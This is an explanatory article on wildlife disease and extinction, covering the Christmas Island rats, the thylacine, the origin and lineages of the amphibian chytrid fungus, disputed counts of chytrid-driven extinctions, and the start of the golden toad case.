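Black rats might instead have killed or outcompeted the native species. Wyatt and colleagues argue against this because black rats have lived alongside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands, in some cases probably for centuries. They add that the Christmas Island shrew, which should have been vulnerable to black rats but not to a rat parasite, was still alive in 1985. Black rats therefore don't always eliminate other small mammals, but they could still have done so on Christmas Island. The speed of the collapse and the sick animals on the paths are better evidence for disease.

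MacPhee and Greenwood, who both worked on the DNA study, consider it the only one that meets the proper standard for identifying disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction. The study establishes that a new parasite was infecting Maclear's rat during its final years, but the case for the bulldog rat is only an inference, because no infected specimen is known. *Temporal and spatial dynamics of trypanosomes infecting the brush-tailed bettong*, a later study of an endangered Australian marsupial, omits this distinction and cites the evidence as linking *T. lewisi* to the extinction of both rats.

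### How many extinctions do the records attribute to disease?

Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) linked 31 of 833 extinctions to disease, using the IUCN Red List and the scientific literature. That count includes extinctions in which disease was only one of several causes. MacPhee and Greenwood report that Smith and colleagues found 18 bird losses at least partly attributed to disease, and that 16 of these were in Hawaiʻi, where the birds also faced other threats.

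The records are just as uncertain for living species. Smith and colleagues examined 223 critically endangered species that the IUCN listed as threatened by disease. According to MacPhee and Greenwood, Smith's team found no conclusive evidence for the overwhelming majority of these species that disease was contributing to their endangerment.

McCallum and colleagues also cite a survey of the 2006 Red List that found 54 mammal species with parasites or pathogens among their listed threats. When the survey's researchers looked for the evidence behind each listing, they could name a specific parasite for only 34 of the species, and for six they found no sign that anyone had studied the animal's diseases. The dibbler, a small Australian marsupial, seems to have been listed as a victim of parasites through a misunderstanding, because the pathogen was killing plants in its habitat.

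### Are the counts too low?

McCallum and colleagues argue that figures like these underestimate disease's toll because disease is easy to overlook. An investigator who finds an obvious threat such as logging may not look for another. Preece, Abell and colleagues (2017), in *A guide for ecologists*, add that investigators commonly ignore or dismiss disease, partly because diseased animals often show little or no obvious sign of illness.

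The mammal survey supports this argument. Its list omitted several well-known cases, including distemper in lions and black-footed ferrets. Among the most endangered even-toed hoofed mammals, such as antelope and deer, only 12% had any published record of parasites in the wild. The list also contained no bats. It was compiled in 2006, before anyone had recognised white-nose syndrome as a threat. Biologists first detected the disease in North America that year, and it went on to kill millions of bats.

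The date also matters for amphibians, because the estimate of more than 70 extinctions from Bd would by itself more than double the total of 31. Researchers dispute how much of that estimate the evidence supports.

However, the records also name disease as a threat in cases where no one has confirmed it. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that the Red List named the disease as a threat to nearly a quarter of all threatened or extinct amphibians, but researchers had confirmed illness from Bd in only a minority of those species. Some of the others may well have had the disease, but their listings were based on suspicion.

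The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, shows how disease can become the default explanation. Farmers and hunters killed thylacines for a government bounty because they blamed the animals for attacks on sheep. The number of bounties paid fell suddenly after 1905, and the last known wild thylacine was captured in 1933. Several researchers argued that hunting alone could not explain the collapse, so there must also have been an epidemic. An earlier population model seemed to support them, because it predicted that thylacines would survive the recorded level of hunting.

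There is some direct evidence that thylacines were ill. In *The thylacine's last straw*, Paddle collected reports from museum staff, zoo curators and vets of a disease that more than halved the lifespan of captive thylacines and mainly affected the young. He argued that accounts of wild thylacines matched its symptoms and that the disease was a major factor in the extinction. But animals in crowded zoos can catch diseases that are rare in the wild. MacPhee and Greenwood write that the outbreaks resembled distemper. If an RNA virus of that kind caused them, museum specimens will probably never confirm it.

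In *No need for disease* (2013), Prowse and colleagues tested whether disease was needed to explain the thylacine's extinction. When they modelled thylacines alone, the population usually survived, even with an epidemic between 1906 and 1909, unless they assumed heavier hunting, a smaller starting population or slower breeding. They then added the thylacine's prey, which declined as introduced sheep competed with them for food. In these models, thylacines readily died out without any disease.

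A model that reproduces the extinction without disease undermines the claim that an epidemic was necessary. It doesn't prove that there was no epidemic, since a model can reproduce an extinction for the wrong reasons. The original argument inferred disease by eliminating the alternatives, but left out the loss of prey. Any argument by elimination has the same weakness, particularly when the supposed pathogen leaves no trace.

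Preece and colleagues recommend that investigators always consider disease as a possible factor "unless proven otherwise". This is sensible for a species in decline, because a few unnecessary tests do much less harm than a missed epidemic. The same rule would work poorly for counting past extinctions, since nobody can prove that a vanished species was free of disease. McCallum and colleagues are probably right that the published counts are too low, but we can't tell from the gaps in the evidence how many extinctions they leave out.

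Samples taken while a species is still alive can prevent some of these disputes. Christmas Island has since lost another mammal, the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat that began an unexplained decline in the 1980s and had apparently died out by 2010. MacPhee and Greenwood suggest that biologists might still be able to find out whether disease was involved if someone collected suitable samples in time.

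## Where did the frog-killing chytrid fungus come from?

The chytrid fungus Bd probably came from East Asia, and people probably spread its most destructive strain around the world in the 20th century by moving live amphibians between continents. Researchers have much more evidence for this than they had for the Christmas Island rats, because museums hold many frogs from before and after the declines. Bd also still infects living animals, so biologists can collect it and sequence its DNA.

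### How Bd infects and kills

A Bd infection starts when a zoospore, a spore that swims with a whip-like tail, reaches an amphibian's skin. It loses the tail and grows inside the outer cells, which contain keratin, the tough protein in hair and fingernails. Over four or five days in good conditions, it becomes a round sac full of new zoospores. The sac then releases them through a tube to the skin's surface. Some swim to other hosts, but others settle on the same animal, so a light infection can become a heavy one within weeks.

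As the infection builds up, the skin thickens and stops exchanging salts properly. Voyles and colleagues (2009), in *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines*, measured the effect in green tree frogs. In sick frogs, the movement of salts through the skin fell by more than half. Sodium in the blood fell by about 20% and potassium by about 50%. The heart needs both to produce the electrical signals for each beat, and the frogs died of cardiac arrest. Blood from heavily infected wild frogs later showed similar losses, so the laboratory result seems to hold in nature.

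Bd needs moisture, because its zoospores die when they dry out, and it prefers cool conditions. In culture it grows best at about 17–25 °C and dies at around 30 °C, which makes tropical mountain streams close to ideal. Tadpoles usually survive infection because they have keratin only in their mouthparts. As they turn into adults, keratin forms across their skin and the fungus can spread with it. Adults of some species, including the American bullfrog, tolerate infection and also sustain the fungus.

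Bd infections can grow in Yosemite toads while the toads lie dormant on land, according to research described by Daversa (2026) in *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infections proliferate during amphibian terrestrial dormancy*. Plants may also help Bd persist. In *Evaluating bromeliads as environmental reservoirs*, Moretta-Urdiales, McCracken and colleagues (2026) tested the rainwater that bromeliads in Ecuador hold between their leaves, and detected Bd in 11.3% of the plants, compared with 23.0% of the amphibians they swabbed. But a DNA test can't distinguish living spores from dead ones, so the bromeliads are only a possible reservoir.

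### The discovery

In 1998 Lee Berger and colleagues reported the same unfamiliar chytrid fungus in the skin of dead and dying frogs from rainforests on opposite sides of the Pacific, in Queensland and Panama, where frogs had been dying in large numbers. Their experiments supported the conclusion that the infection was fatal. The finding was surprising because biologists knew chytrids mainly as microbes that break down dead matter or infect algae and invertebrates, and nobody had reported one parasitising a vertebrate.

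Joyce Longcore and colleagues formally described the chytrid fungus in 1999, after growing it from a blue poison dart frog that had died at the National Zoo in Washington. The second half of its name, *dendrobatidis*, refers to poison dart frogs.

By then amphibian declines were well past their peak, which came in the 1980s according to *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic* (Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore had to trace the fungus's early spread from museum specimens and the DNA of its living descendants.

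### Two early theories

*Distribution and Genetic Diversity of the Amphibian Chytrid in Japan* describes the two main explanations for the sudden outbreaks. Under the novel pathogen hypothesis, Bd was new to the places where frogs were dying, and trade had brought it there. Under the endemic pathogen hypothesis, Bd had lived in those places for a long time, and environmental change made the frogs more vulnerable to it.

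The best-known early version of the first theory put the source in southern Africa. For *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* (2004), Weldon, du Preez and colleagues examined preserved frogs and found Bd in an African clawed frog collected in 1938, the earliest case then known. Frogs in the region carried the fungus without any sign of a countrywide decline. An obvious route out of Africa was the trade in live clawed frogs, which laboratories around the world imported from the 1930s for pregnancy tests, because a female injected with a pregnant woman's urine lays eggs within hours.

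Both theories could explain the evidence biologists had in 2004. To choose between them, researchers needed to know how the strains on different continents were related.

### Why genetic diversity points to East Asia

O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines*, compared the genomes of 234 samples of Bd from infected amphibians. They sequenced 177 of these themselves, from every continent proposed as the source, and took the rest from earlier studies.

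A fungal population that has lived in one region for a long time accumulates many mutations. If people move a few infected animals to another continent, those animals carry only a small part of that variety. The source region should therefore have the most diverse fungus. O'Hanlon and colleagues found the greatest diversity in a lineage from the Korean peninsula, now called Bd-Asia1. On average, two isolates from this lineage differed at about three times as many positions in the genome as two isolates from any other lineage.

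Bd-Asia1 also shared more of its genetic variants with the rest of the world's Bd than any other lineage did. Its pattern of mutations fitted a population that had long been stable, whereas the other lineages showed signs of sudden growth, strong natural selection or both. The Korean frogs that carried it were not visibly ill, which would be expected if they had evolved alongside it.

The researchers had only eight isolates of this lineage, seven from wild South Korean frogs and one from the pet trade in Belgium, and they thought Korea probably held only a fraction of the fungus's diversity in Asia. *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens* later supported this view by mentioning a further lineage, Bd-Asia3, that is widespread in Southeast Asia. "East Asia" is therefore a safer answer than "Korea". In 2026, *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution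 of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages* still described East Asia as the most likely origin.

Museum records alone would not identify Korea as the source. *Early 1900s Detection of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Korean Amphibians* reports infected Korean frogs from about a century ago, but the fungus was in the United States by 1888 and in Mexico by 1894, according to *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico*. The oldest known case is a specimen collected in Bolivia in 1863. Where the earliest record comes from depends mostly on where people collected frogs and which specimens were later tested.

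### How old is the global strain?

Earlier estimates of the age of Bd-GPL, the strain behind most declines, ranged from about 100 to 26,000 years. If the strain is 26,000 years old, modern trade could not have created it, although trade could still have spread it.

O'Hanlon and colleagues dated Bd-GPL from its mutation rate. Isolates collected in 2016 have had 18 more years to accumulate mutations than isolates collected in 1998, so the number of extra mutations in the later isolates gives the rate. Dividing the genetic distance back to the common ancestor by this rate gives the ancestor's age. The method worked only for Bd-GPL, because in the other lineages the number of mutations did not clearly rise with the collection date.

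Recombination, the exchange of stretches of DNA between strains, can introduce many differences at once and make a lineage look older than it is. The researchers therefore based their estimate on DNA that rarely recombines: the mitochondrial genome, which cells store separately from their main chromosomes, and one long stretch of the nuclear genome.

| DNA used | Central estimate for the common ancestor | 95% range |
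|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1898 | 1809–1941 |
| Mitochondrial | 1962 | 1859–1988 |
| Mitochondrial, plus dates of early detections | 1975 | 1939–1989 |

The measured mutation rates were more than 300 times faster than the rate used for the oldest estimate, 26,400 years. Dividing that estimate by 300 gives 88 years, so the choice of rate explains most of the disagreement between the estimates.

The paper's summary puts the emergence in the early 20th century, but the table allows any date from the early 19th century to the 1980s. The late end is unlikely, because one of the detections used for the third estimate was in Central America in 1972, three years before that estimate's central date. The first shipment may also have come well after the common ancestor, since Bd-GPL could have circulated in Asia for decades before it left. O'Hanlon and colleagues describe its route out as unknown.

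### How the lineages differ

| Lineage | Where it mainly lives | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bd-GPL | Worldwide | Most disease-linked declines |
| Bd-Cape | Africa | Often mild, but caused one extinction in the wild |
| Bd-Asia1 | Korean peninsula | Mild in native frogs |
| Bd-Brazil (also Bd-Asia2) | Brazil's Atlantic Forest, and bullfrogs elsewhere | Usually mild in native frogs |
| Bd-Asia3 | Southeast Asia | Apparently mild in native amphibians |

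O'Hanlon and colleagues tested virulence by exposing young common toads to four types of Bd. Bd-GPL infected and killed more toads than Bd-Cape, Bd-Asia1 or a Swiss isolate related to Bd-Asia1. But among isolates from around the world, Bd-GPL and Bd-Cape did not differ significantly in how often they came from cases of disease. Both were linked to disease more often than the Asian and Brazilian lineages.

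The Kihansi spray toad, which lived only in the spray of waterfalls in one Tanzanian gorge, shows how destructive Bd-Cape can be. In 2000 a hydropower dam cut the flow of water to a tenth, and the population fell below 2,000. Conservation work restored some of the habitat, and by June 2003 there were almost 18,000 toads. Then they died out in the wild. Toads collected between 1996 and 2002 had no Bd, but those that died in 2003 had severe infections. *Archival mitogenomes* (Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues, 2024) sequenced the fungus from two of the dead toads and identified it as Bd-Cape. Other amphibians in the same mountains now carry this lineage with no sign of decline.

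A strain that is mild in its home region can therefore be deadly elsewhere. Boyette and colleagues give similar examples for Bd-Asia1 in the wild and Bd-Brazil in laboratory experiments.

### What remains of the older theories

The African theory has lost most of its support. Infected specimens from the Americas are several decades older than the 1938 clawed frog, and southern Africa's lineage may have arrived recently. Sewell and colleagues dated the common ancestor of the region's Bd-Cape isolates to about 1991, with a range of 1944 to 2003. The 1938 infection predates this range, so another strain may already have been present, or the modern isolates may descend from only part of an older population. Clawed frogs could still have carried Bd abroad, even if they were not its original hosts.

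Bd has clearly been in parts of Asia for a long time, and an old local strain may also exist in Brazil. But where there is a local strain, the arrival of a deadlier one can go unnoticed, because most tests on museum frogs detect Bd without identifying the strain.

Boyette and colleagues tested the two explanations at Boracéia, a research station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest where several frog species crashed or vanished between 1979 and 1982. They swabbed 327 museum frogs from the site. None of the 230 collected before the crash tested positive for the fungus, but 57 of the 97 collected afterwards did, according to ECOticias' *Smithsonian scientists swabbed 327 museum frogs* (2026). In frogs from the first year of sampling after the crash, they detected only the Bd-GPL strain.

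This is strong evidence that Bd-GPL invaded at about the time of the declines, but a rare local strain could have escaped notice. If one frog in 100 had carried it, even a perfect test of 230 frogs would have had about a 10% chance of missing it. Nobody collected frogs there from 1978 to 1982, so the exact order of events is unknown. ECOticias also reports that the declining species that were still common enough to collect afterwards tested negative. Infected frogs of those species may have died before anyone could collect them, but the specimens can't show whether they did.

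Environmental change may still affect how severe an outbreak becomes, since Bd depends heavily on temperature and moisture. But the Boracéia frogs are evidence against the stronger claim that a fungus already common in the forest suddenly turned deadly.

### How people moved it

The American bullfrog, which is farmed for food, is a good carrier of Bd because it tolerates the fungus. Farmers raise it in crowded conditions and ship it alive, and it also escapes and settles in the wild. The bullfrog trade is central to a dispute over Bd-Brazil, a strain that biologists first identified in Brazil in 2012 and later found in bullfrogs in Korea. O'Hanlon and colleagues could not tell which way it had travelled.

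A newer study, led by Luisa Ribeiro at the State University of Campinas, argues that the strain went from Brazil to Asia. Julião (2026) reports in *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil and spread around the world* that the team examined 3,617 frog-meat trade routes among 48 countries. Brazil exported to the United States from 1991 to 2009, and the United States exported to South Korea in 2004 and 2008. The strain was found in a live-frog market in Michigan in 2009 and on a Korean bullfrog farm in 2014, according to The Wildlife Society's *Lethal frog fungus has origins in Brazil*. The team found no trade route that would have taken the strain from Korea to Brazil.

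The most important argument for a Brazilian origin is that researchers had identified Bd-Brazil in a Brazilian frog from the 1910s, before bullfrogs reached Brazil in 1935. However, that identification comes from a 2014 study, and O'Hanlon and colleagues had criticised the short DNA marker behind such results as a poor guide to lineage. Ribeiro's team also tested 2,280 museum amphibians from around the world and found Bd in 40, but could not identify the strain in most of those. Bruce Waldman, who worked on the 2018 paper but not the new one, told The Wildlife Society that the evidence for a Brazilian origin was strong. A Brazilian origin seems the better-supported view for this strain, and it does not contradict the Asian origin of Bd-GPL.

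**Pets and laboratory animals.** O'Hanlon and colleagues found all the main lineages in traded amphibians, and in ten cases the animals carried a strain foreign to the region. For *Presence of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Native Amphibians Exported from Madagascar* (2014), Kolby tested 565 animals on arrival in the United States and found Bd in three. At that rate, a buyer who tested 50 animals would usually miss the fungus.

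People also transport amphibians by accident. Asian common toads, for example, reached Madagascar hidden in mining equipment. Bd may also spread over shorter distances without human help, since studies suggest that fog, rainwater and biting midges can carry it.

Trade remains dangerous even where Bd is already present, because it can bring in new strains that interbreed with the existing ones. O'Hanlon and colleagues identified three hybrids, including two crosses between Bd-GPL and Bd-Cape in South Africa. The amphibian biologist Karen Lips told The Scientist, in *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*, that Bd is "a whole portfolio of pathogens", so countries with one strain still have reason to keep out the others.

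### Places that still appear free of Bd

Bd has reached every continent except Antarctica, but some areas rich in amphibians seem to have escaped it. One is New Guinea, home to 6% of the world's frogs. *Disease surveillance of the amphibian chytrid fungus Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Papua New Guinea* (Bower, Jennings and colleagues, 2020) called the island the largest landmass where Bd remained undetected. RNZ's *The race to save Papua New Guinea's frogs* (2024) still described Papua New Guinea, the eastern half of the island, as unaffected.

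Bd could be disastrous if it reached New Guinea. It has devastated mountain populations in two Australian frog families that also live in New Guinea's highlands, according to *Melanesia holds the world's most diverse and intact insular amphibian fauna*. Researchers estimate that it would endanger about 100 New Guinea species, Cosmos reports in *Deadly frog fungus completely absent from New Guinea*. Conservationists near Port Moresby are raising a captive frog population in case the fungus arrives.

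A much smaller refuge is the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta, an isolated mountain range in northern Colombia with at least 48 amphibian species, 25 of which live nowhere else. Researchers took more than 2,210 samples from amphibians over five years and did not find Bd (Fortich, *El hongo que causó un "apocalipsis" de anfibios*, 2026). They also tested water for Bd DNA. The German science news service idw reports that none of the 34 sites in the range and surrounding lowlands had the fungus (*Letztes Refugium vor tödlichem Amphibienpilz in Kolumbien bedroht*, 2026).

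A highly virulent strain lives about 20 kilometres from the range. The hot, dry lowlands in between have probably kept it out, but the mountains are cool and wet enough for it. In infection trials on three of the local species, a harlequin toad species coped fairly well, but the frog *Cryptobatrachus boulengeri* was highly susceptible. The researchers want visitors to disinfect their shoes, tyres and equipment before entering the region.

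## How many amphibian species has chytrid fungus wiped out?

Chytrid fungus has wiped out 90 amphibian species in the wild, according to the most widely cited estimate, from Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They also linked the disease it causes, chytridiomycosis, to declines in 411 surviving species. The estimate of 90 is plausible and may even be too low, but most of the evidence for it is circumstantial. Critics agree that the disease has caused amphibian declines, but dispute whether the published data support such a precise count.

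### How the researchers reached 501 and 90

The 41 researchers drew on the Red List, published studies and consultations with amphibian specialists worldwide. They graded each species' decline on a five-step scale, from a loss of less than 20% to confirmed extinction. They counted 501 species that had declined over about half a century, or 6.5% of all described amphibian species. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Bsal accounted for one species, the fire salamander, and Bd for the other 500.

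A species could be counted even if disease was only one of several causes. Scheele and colleagues considered chytridiomycosis the main cause for many species, especially where frogs died in large numbers in undisturbed habitat. In other cases, the disease worsened the effects of habitat loss, climate change or introduced species.

The researchers relied on diagnoses of fatal infection in wild animals where they could. But many species had declined before anyone knew the disease existed, so the researchers checked whether those declines fitted the way Bd spreads and kills. They also scored the strength of the evidence for each species.

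| Evidence linking the decline to chytridiomycosis | Share of species | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion only | 11.6% | 58 |
| One or more lines of correlative evidence | 83.8% | 420 |
| Robust sampling before and after the decline | 4.6% | 23 |

Correlative evidence, such as the decline of other frog species in the same area, can make disease the most likely explanation for a species' disappearance, but it doesn't show what killed those frogs.

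### Which species suffered most

Most of the declines were in the tropics of the Americas and Australia. Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean had 228 of the 501 species, and South America outside Brazil had 150. Brazil had 50, Australia and New Zealand 44, Africa 14, the rest of North America 10 and Europe 5. Asia had no reported declines, which fits the evidence that Bd originated there. But biologists know less about amphibian populations in Asia and Africa, so they may have missed declines there.

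Three groups of frogs accounted for 45% of the severe declines and extinctions: harlequin toads (*Atelopus*), Andean water frogs (*Telmatobius*) and *Craugastor*, a large genus found mainly in Central America. Declines were generally worst among large species that live in wet regions and depend on permanent water. Wet conditions suit Bd, and large amphibians usually take longer to mature, so their populations recover more slowly.

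Species with wide ranges did better, perhaps because some of their habitat was too hot or dry for the fungus. Part of this difference may come from how biologists collect evidence, since they can more easily confirm that a frog has disappeared if it lived in only one valley.

The declines peaked in the 1980s, with a smaller peak in the early 2000s as more species declined in western South America. Of the 292 surviving species whose recent trend Scheele and colleagues knew, 60 showed early signs of recovery and 197 were still declining. Most of the recoveries were small increases in individual populations. A species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had an estimated chance of recovery of less than one in ten. The number of extinctions could therefore keep rising even if Bd never reaches another region.

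### Could anyone check the evidence?

Lambert and 13 co-authors (2020) tried to reproduce the study's evidence scores from its accompanying spreadsheet. Four columns recorded common types of correlative evidence, but 22% of their cells were blank or contained unclear entries such as "likely (no data)". When the team recalculated the scores from these columns, more than half of the species changed category. Many dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone.

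The cited papers did not always support the scores. For 21 species with a score for correlative evidence, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Lambert's team also checked the references for the 23 species with the highest score and could clearly confirm that score for at most five. Some of the references attributed the declines to other threats. The critics added that experts may overestimate the threat they know best, which is why formal methods require them to document how they reached each judgement.

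Doubts about the list also affect the findings on which frogs are most vulnerable. If experts blamed Bd for a decline partly because the frog lived beside a mountain stream, an analysis of their list would find that Bd mainly harms frogs that live beside mountain streams. Scheele and colleagues adjusted that analysis for the strength of evidence, but the adjustment is reliable only if the evidence was scored accurately.

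Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* that the four columns covered only the types of evidence that were easiest to classify. The scores drew on 454 references and, in some cases, on the judgement of specialists, who answered structured questions and checked one another's assessments. They also said the critics had overlooked eight worked examples in the original spreadsheet.

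Scheele and colleagues also defended using papers written before Bd was discovered. For example, a biologist reported in 1989 that Australia's corroboree frogs were declining during a drought. Later research showed that chytridiomycosis was involved, and the 1989 paper is still valuable as a record of when and where the frogs disappeared. Scheele and colleagues argued that ignoring such evidence would bias a global count towards countries that can afford to monitor their wildlife. They noted that the critics' stricter method had even cast doubt on well-documented cases, such as the collapse of fire salamanders in northern Europe.

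The critics showed that outsiders can't check many of the scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know why a particular species declined. But this doesn't show that the total is too high, because a species may have died of Bd even if the only published support is an expert's opinion. The critics offered no count of their own.

The reply makes a good case for using old field records, but its eight worked examples do not let readers check all 501 judgements. It also claims "unambiguous evidence" for all 501 species, which is too strong, because the original study classed the evidence for 58 of them as expert opinion alone. The safest conclusion is that Bd has caused hundreds of declines, but its role in many individual species remains uncertain. That uncertainty may be greater for the 90 extinctions, because biologists can no longer test wild members of those species.

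### Why the Red List has so few confirmed extinctions

The second Global Amphibian Assessment, which reviewed 8,011 species for the Red List, found only 37 documented extinctions from all causes. The total could be as high as 222 if every species tagged "Possibly Extinct" is extinct (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023, *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*).

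| Count | Species | Causes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheele and colleagues: confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild | 90 | Chytridiomycosis, alone or with other threats | About 50 years |
| Luedtke and colleagues: Extinct | 37 | All | About 150 years |
| Luedtke and colleagues: Extinct or Possibly Extinct | 222 | All | About 150 years |

The counts of 37 and 90 differ mostly because they use different standards for declaring a species extinct. Many frogs that nobody has seen for decades have not met the Red List's strict test. Even if Bd had caused all 37 documented extinctions, more than half of the 90 would be species that the Red List does not yet count as Extinct. But 23 of the 37 were already extinct by 1980, before the peak in disease-linked declines. Luedtke and colleagues link two of the four most recent additions, a harlequin toad and Australia's sharp-snouted day frog, to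 chytridiomycosis, and the other two to the expansion of farming.

Most of the missing species are in the Possibly Extinct group, which grew from 24 in 1980 to 162 in 2004 and 185 in 2022. Disease was the main driver for 79% of the species that joined the group between 1980 and 2004, and for 89% of those that joined later. Applying these percentages to the group's growth gives about 130 species, well above 90. This is a rough calculation, because some species may have left the group as others joined. The assessment is also newer than the study by Scheele and colleagues and includes many recently described species.

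The two studies are not independent, however. Several researchers worked on both, and Scheele and colleagues used an earlier version of the Red List as a source. Red List assessors also rely on judgement to identify the main driver, choosing the threat that seems to have contributed most. Luedtke and colleagues acknowledge that a more formal way of collecting expert opinion could reduce bias, but think it would take too long to use for every species.

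Neither total shows what Bd did to a particular species. For that, researchers need samples from before and after its decline.

### The frogs of Boracéia

The museum frogs from Boracéia in Brazil were collected before and after frog populations there collapsed in about 1979, and Boyette and colleagues found Bd only in the later ones. Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference, because swabs from 33 of the storage jars contained no Bd DNA. The DNA in the older frogs had partly decayed, but the fragments were still long enough on average for the test to work.

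Pathologists who didn't know the test results also examined skin from 55 of the frogs. They saw the fungus in 14 of the 15 frogs with heavy infections and in none of the 25 that had tested negative.

The result is harder to interpret species by species. Among four species whose numbers had stayed steady, 34 of the 42 later frogs carried Bd. Among four with unclear histories, 23 of 40 did. But among three species that had declined drastically, none of the 15 later frogs did. If Bd caused the collapse, one might expect infection to be more common in the species that declined.

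Boyette and colleagues think this is because of how the frogs breed. The three declining species lay their eggs on land and have no free-swimming tadpoles, so they would have had little contact with Bd in streams and ponds. Six other species were so rare after the collapse that the original collectors found none, and all six breed in or around streams. If they are right, the frogs most exposed to Bd disappeared before anyone could collect them, while more tolerant species survived with the infection. The 15 frogs might instead have been resistant, but frogs that breed on land have shown little resistance to Bd in laboratory experiments.

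This explanation is reasonable, but if the land-breeding frogs rarely encountered the fungus, it is less clear why their numbers fell so sharply. With only 15 frogs, the team also can't rule out an infection rate as high as about 22%. The timing of the invasion fits, but the museum collection provides no direct evidence that Bd killed the species that declined.

Political instability and high fuel prices caused the gap in collecting between 1978 and 1982, so another explanation remains possible. In 2025 Ferrante and colleagues argued that climate change and extreme weather explained Brazil's declines better than Bd. Researchers have the same disagreement about Costa Rica's golden toad. Boyette and colleagues reply that climate and Bd could both have contributed to Brazil's declines, since weather affects how Bd spreads and how well frogs cope with it. They don't extend their conclusion to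 the rest of the Atlantic Forest, where other researchers have reported Bd from more than a century ago.

### The Kihansi spray toad

The evidence is stronger for the Kihansi spray toad of Tanzania, because researchers have specimens of the toad itself that were infected with the fungus. Sewell and colleagues identified the invading Bd-Cape lineage in two of them. In the worst infections from the 2003 crash, the fungus covered more than half of the skin. Researchers found no Bd in 400 toads that conservationists had sent to the United States for breeding. The species was officially extinct in the wild by 2009.

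The dam upstream may still have contributed. Other amphibians nearby, including a close relative of the spray toad, carry the same lineage without getting sick, so Sewell and colleagues suggest that changes to the toad's habitat made the disease worse. If so, disease was the immediate cause of the toad's disappearance but not the only one.

Researchers studied the disease again when conservationists tried to return the toads to the gorge. In February 2022, the conservationists put 1,000 captive-bred toads into ten mesh cages in a restored wetland (Mtui, Haule and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus (Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis)*). To find out whether released toads were starving, they supplied laboratory-reared insects to nine of the cages and none to the tenth. Within four months 93% of the toads had died, and within six months 98% had, with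 heavy losses in every cage.

The researchers later found Bd-Cape in all three batches of preserved carcasses they tested and in a young toad that had died in one of the cages. Three other species in the wetlands also carried it but seemed healthy, so they could be a reservoir. Mtui and colleagues conclude that the fungus probably caused the deaths. The experiment had no cages free of Bd for comparison, and a DNA test can't show that an infection was fatal, but the result closely matches what happened in 2003.

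### Missing frogs and unnoticed declines

Any count of presumed extinctions can fall if a missing frog is found. Biologists can now look for missing species using environmental DNA, the genetic traces that animals leave in water or soil. Lopes, Becker and colleagues (2025) searched water samples from southern Brazil for ten declining or missing species and detected two of them (*Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen*).

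One was a treefrog that still lives elsewhere but had been missing from the site for about ten years. The other was *Cycloramphus cedrensis*, a frog that nobody had recorded anywhere for about 40 years. The team also caught tadpoles and adults matching its description at the same site. Its DNA fragment is identical to that of a closely related frog, and the two may be a single species. The water there contained two lineages of Bd, including Bd-GPL, so the frogs appear to be surviving alongside the fungus.

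In earlier surveys farther north, the same team had detected seven of 32 target species, including one that nobody had seen since 1968. But most of the seven were declining species that biologists had seen in recent years. Across all the surveys, the team found DNA from only two of the 20 target species that had been missing everywhere for at least a decade. The other 18 may not all be extinct, because the method can miss a species that is present.

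Lopes and colleagues list 15 of those 20 missing species as Data Deficient, the Red List category for species too poorly known to place in another category. These frogs are not among the 37 documented extinctions or the 222 possible ones. The rediscovery of *C. cedrensis* therefore doesn't reduce either figure, and some of the frogs still missing could eventually be added to them.

Declines can also go unnoticed in common species. In *Cryptic Declines in a Widespread Australian Frog Complex*, Crawford‐Ash, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) returned to 70 places where people had recorded Bibron's toadlet or Dendy's toadlet before 1990. They found the toadlets at 71% of the lowland sites but only 28% of the highest ones. Bd was also more common at high altitude, infecting seven of 24 toadlets there and one of 15 in the lowlands.

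That pattern fits the damage Bd has done to other mountain frogs, but the samples are so small that chance could explain the difference in infection. The toadlets were also more likely to have survived at sites where the common eastern froglet, a known reservoir for Bd, was abundant, which was the opposite of what Crawford‐Ash and colleagues had expected. The researchers therefore call Bd only a possible contributor to the toadlets' decline.

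## Did climate change or chytrid fungus kill the golden toad?

The chytrid fungus Bd probably killed the golden toad, perhaps with help from a severe drought, but nobody examined a dying toad to confirm this. The species lived only in a few square kilometres of cloud forest above Monteverde, Costa Rica, and it disappeared about a decade before biologists discovered Bd. The forest was a protected reserve, so hunting and logging could not explain the loss. For years the best-known explanation was global warming.

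### What biologists saw at Monteverde

Golden toads spent most of the year underground and came out for a few days each spring to mate in rain pools. *Amphibian Declines and Climate Disturbance* (Pounds and Crump, 1994) reports that more than 1,500 gathered at Brillante, the main breeding site, in April and May 1987. In 1988 a single toad appeared there, and searchers found a few others several kilometres away. Crump saw one male at Brillante on 15 May 1989, and nobody has seen a golden toad since. The IUCN listed the species as Extinct in 2004.

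The local harlequin frog, *Atelopus varius*, disappeared at the same time. Pounds and Crump counted 403 of these frogs along 200 metres of stream in March 1987, the most they had ever seen. By May 1988 there was one frog every 40 metres, and in June there were none. This was a local extinction, because the species also lived elsewhere in Costa Rica and in Panama. Amphibians from six other families became scarce around Monteverde too.

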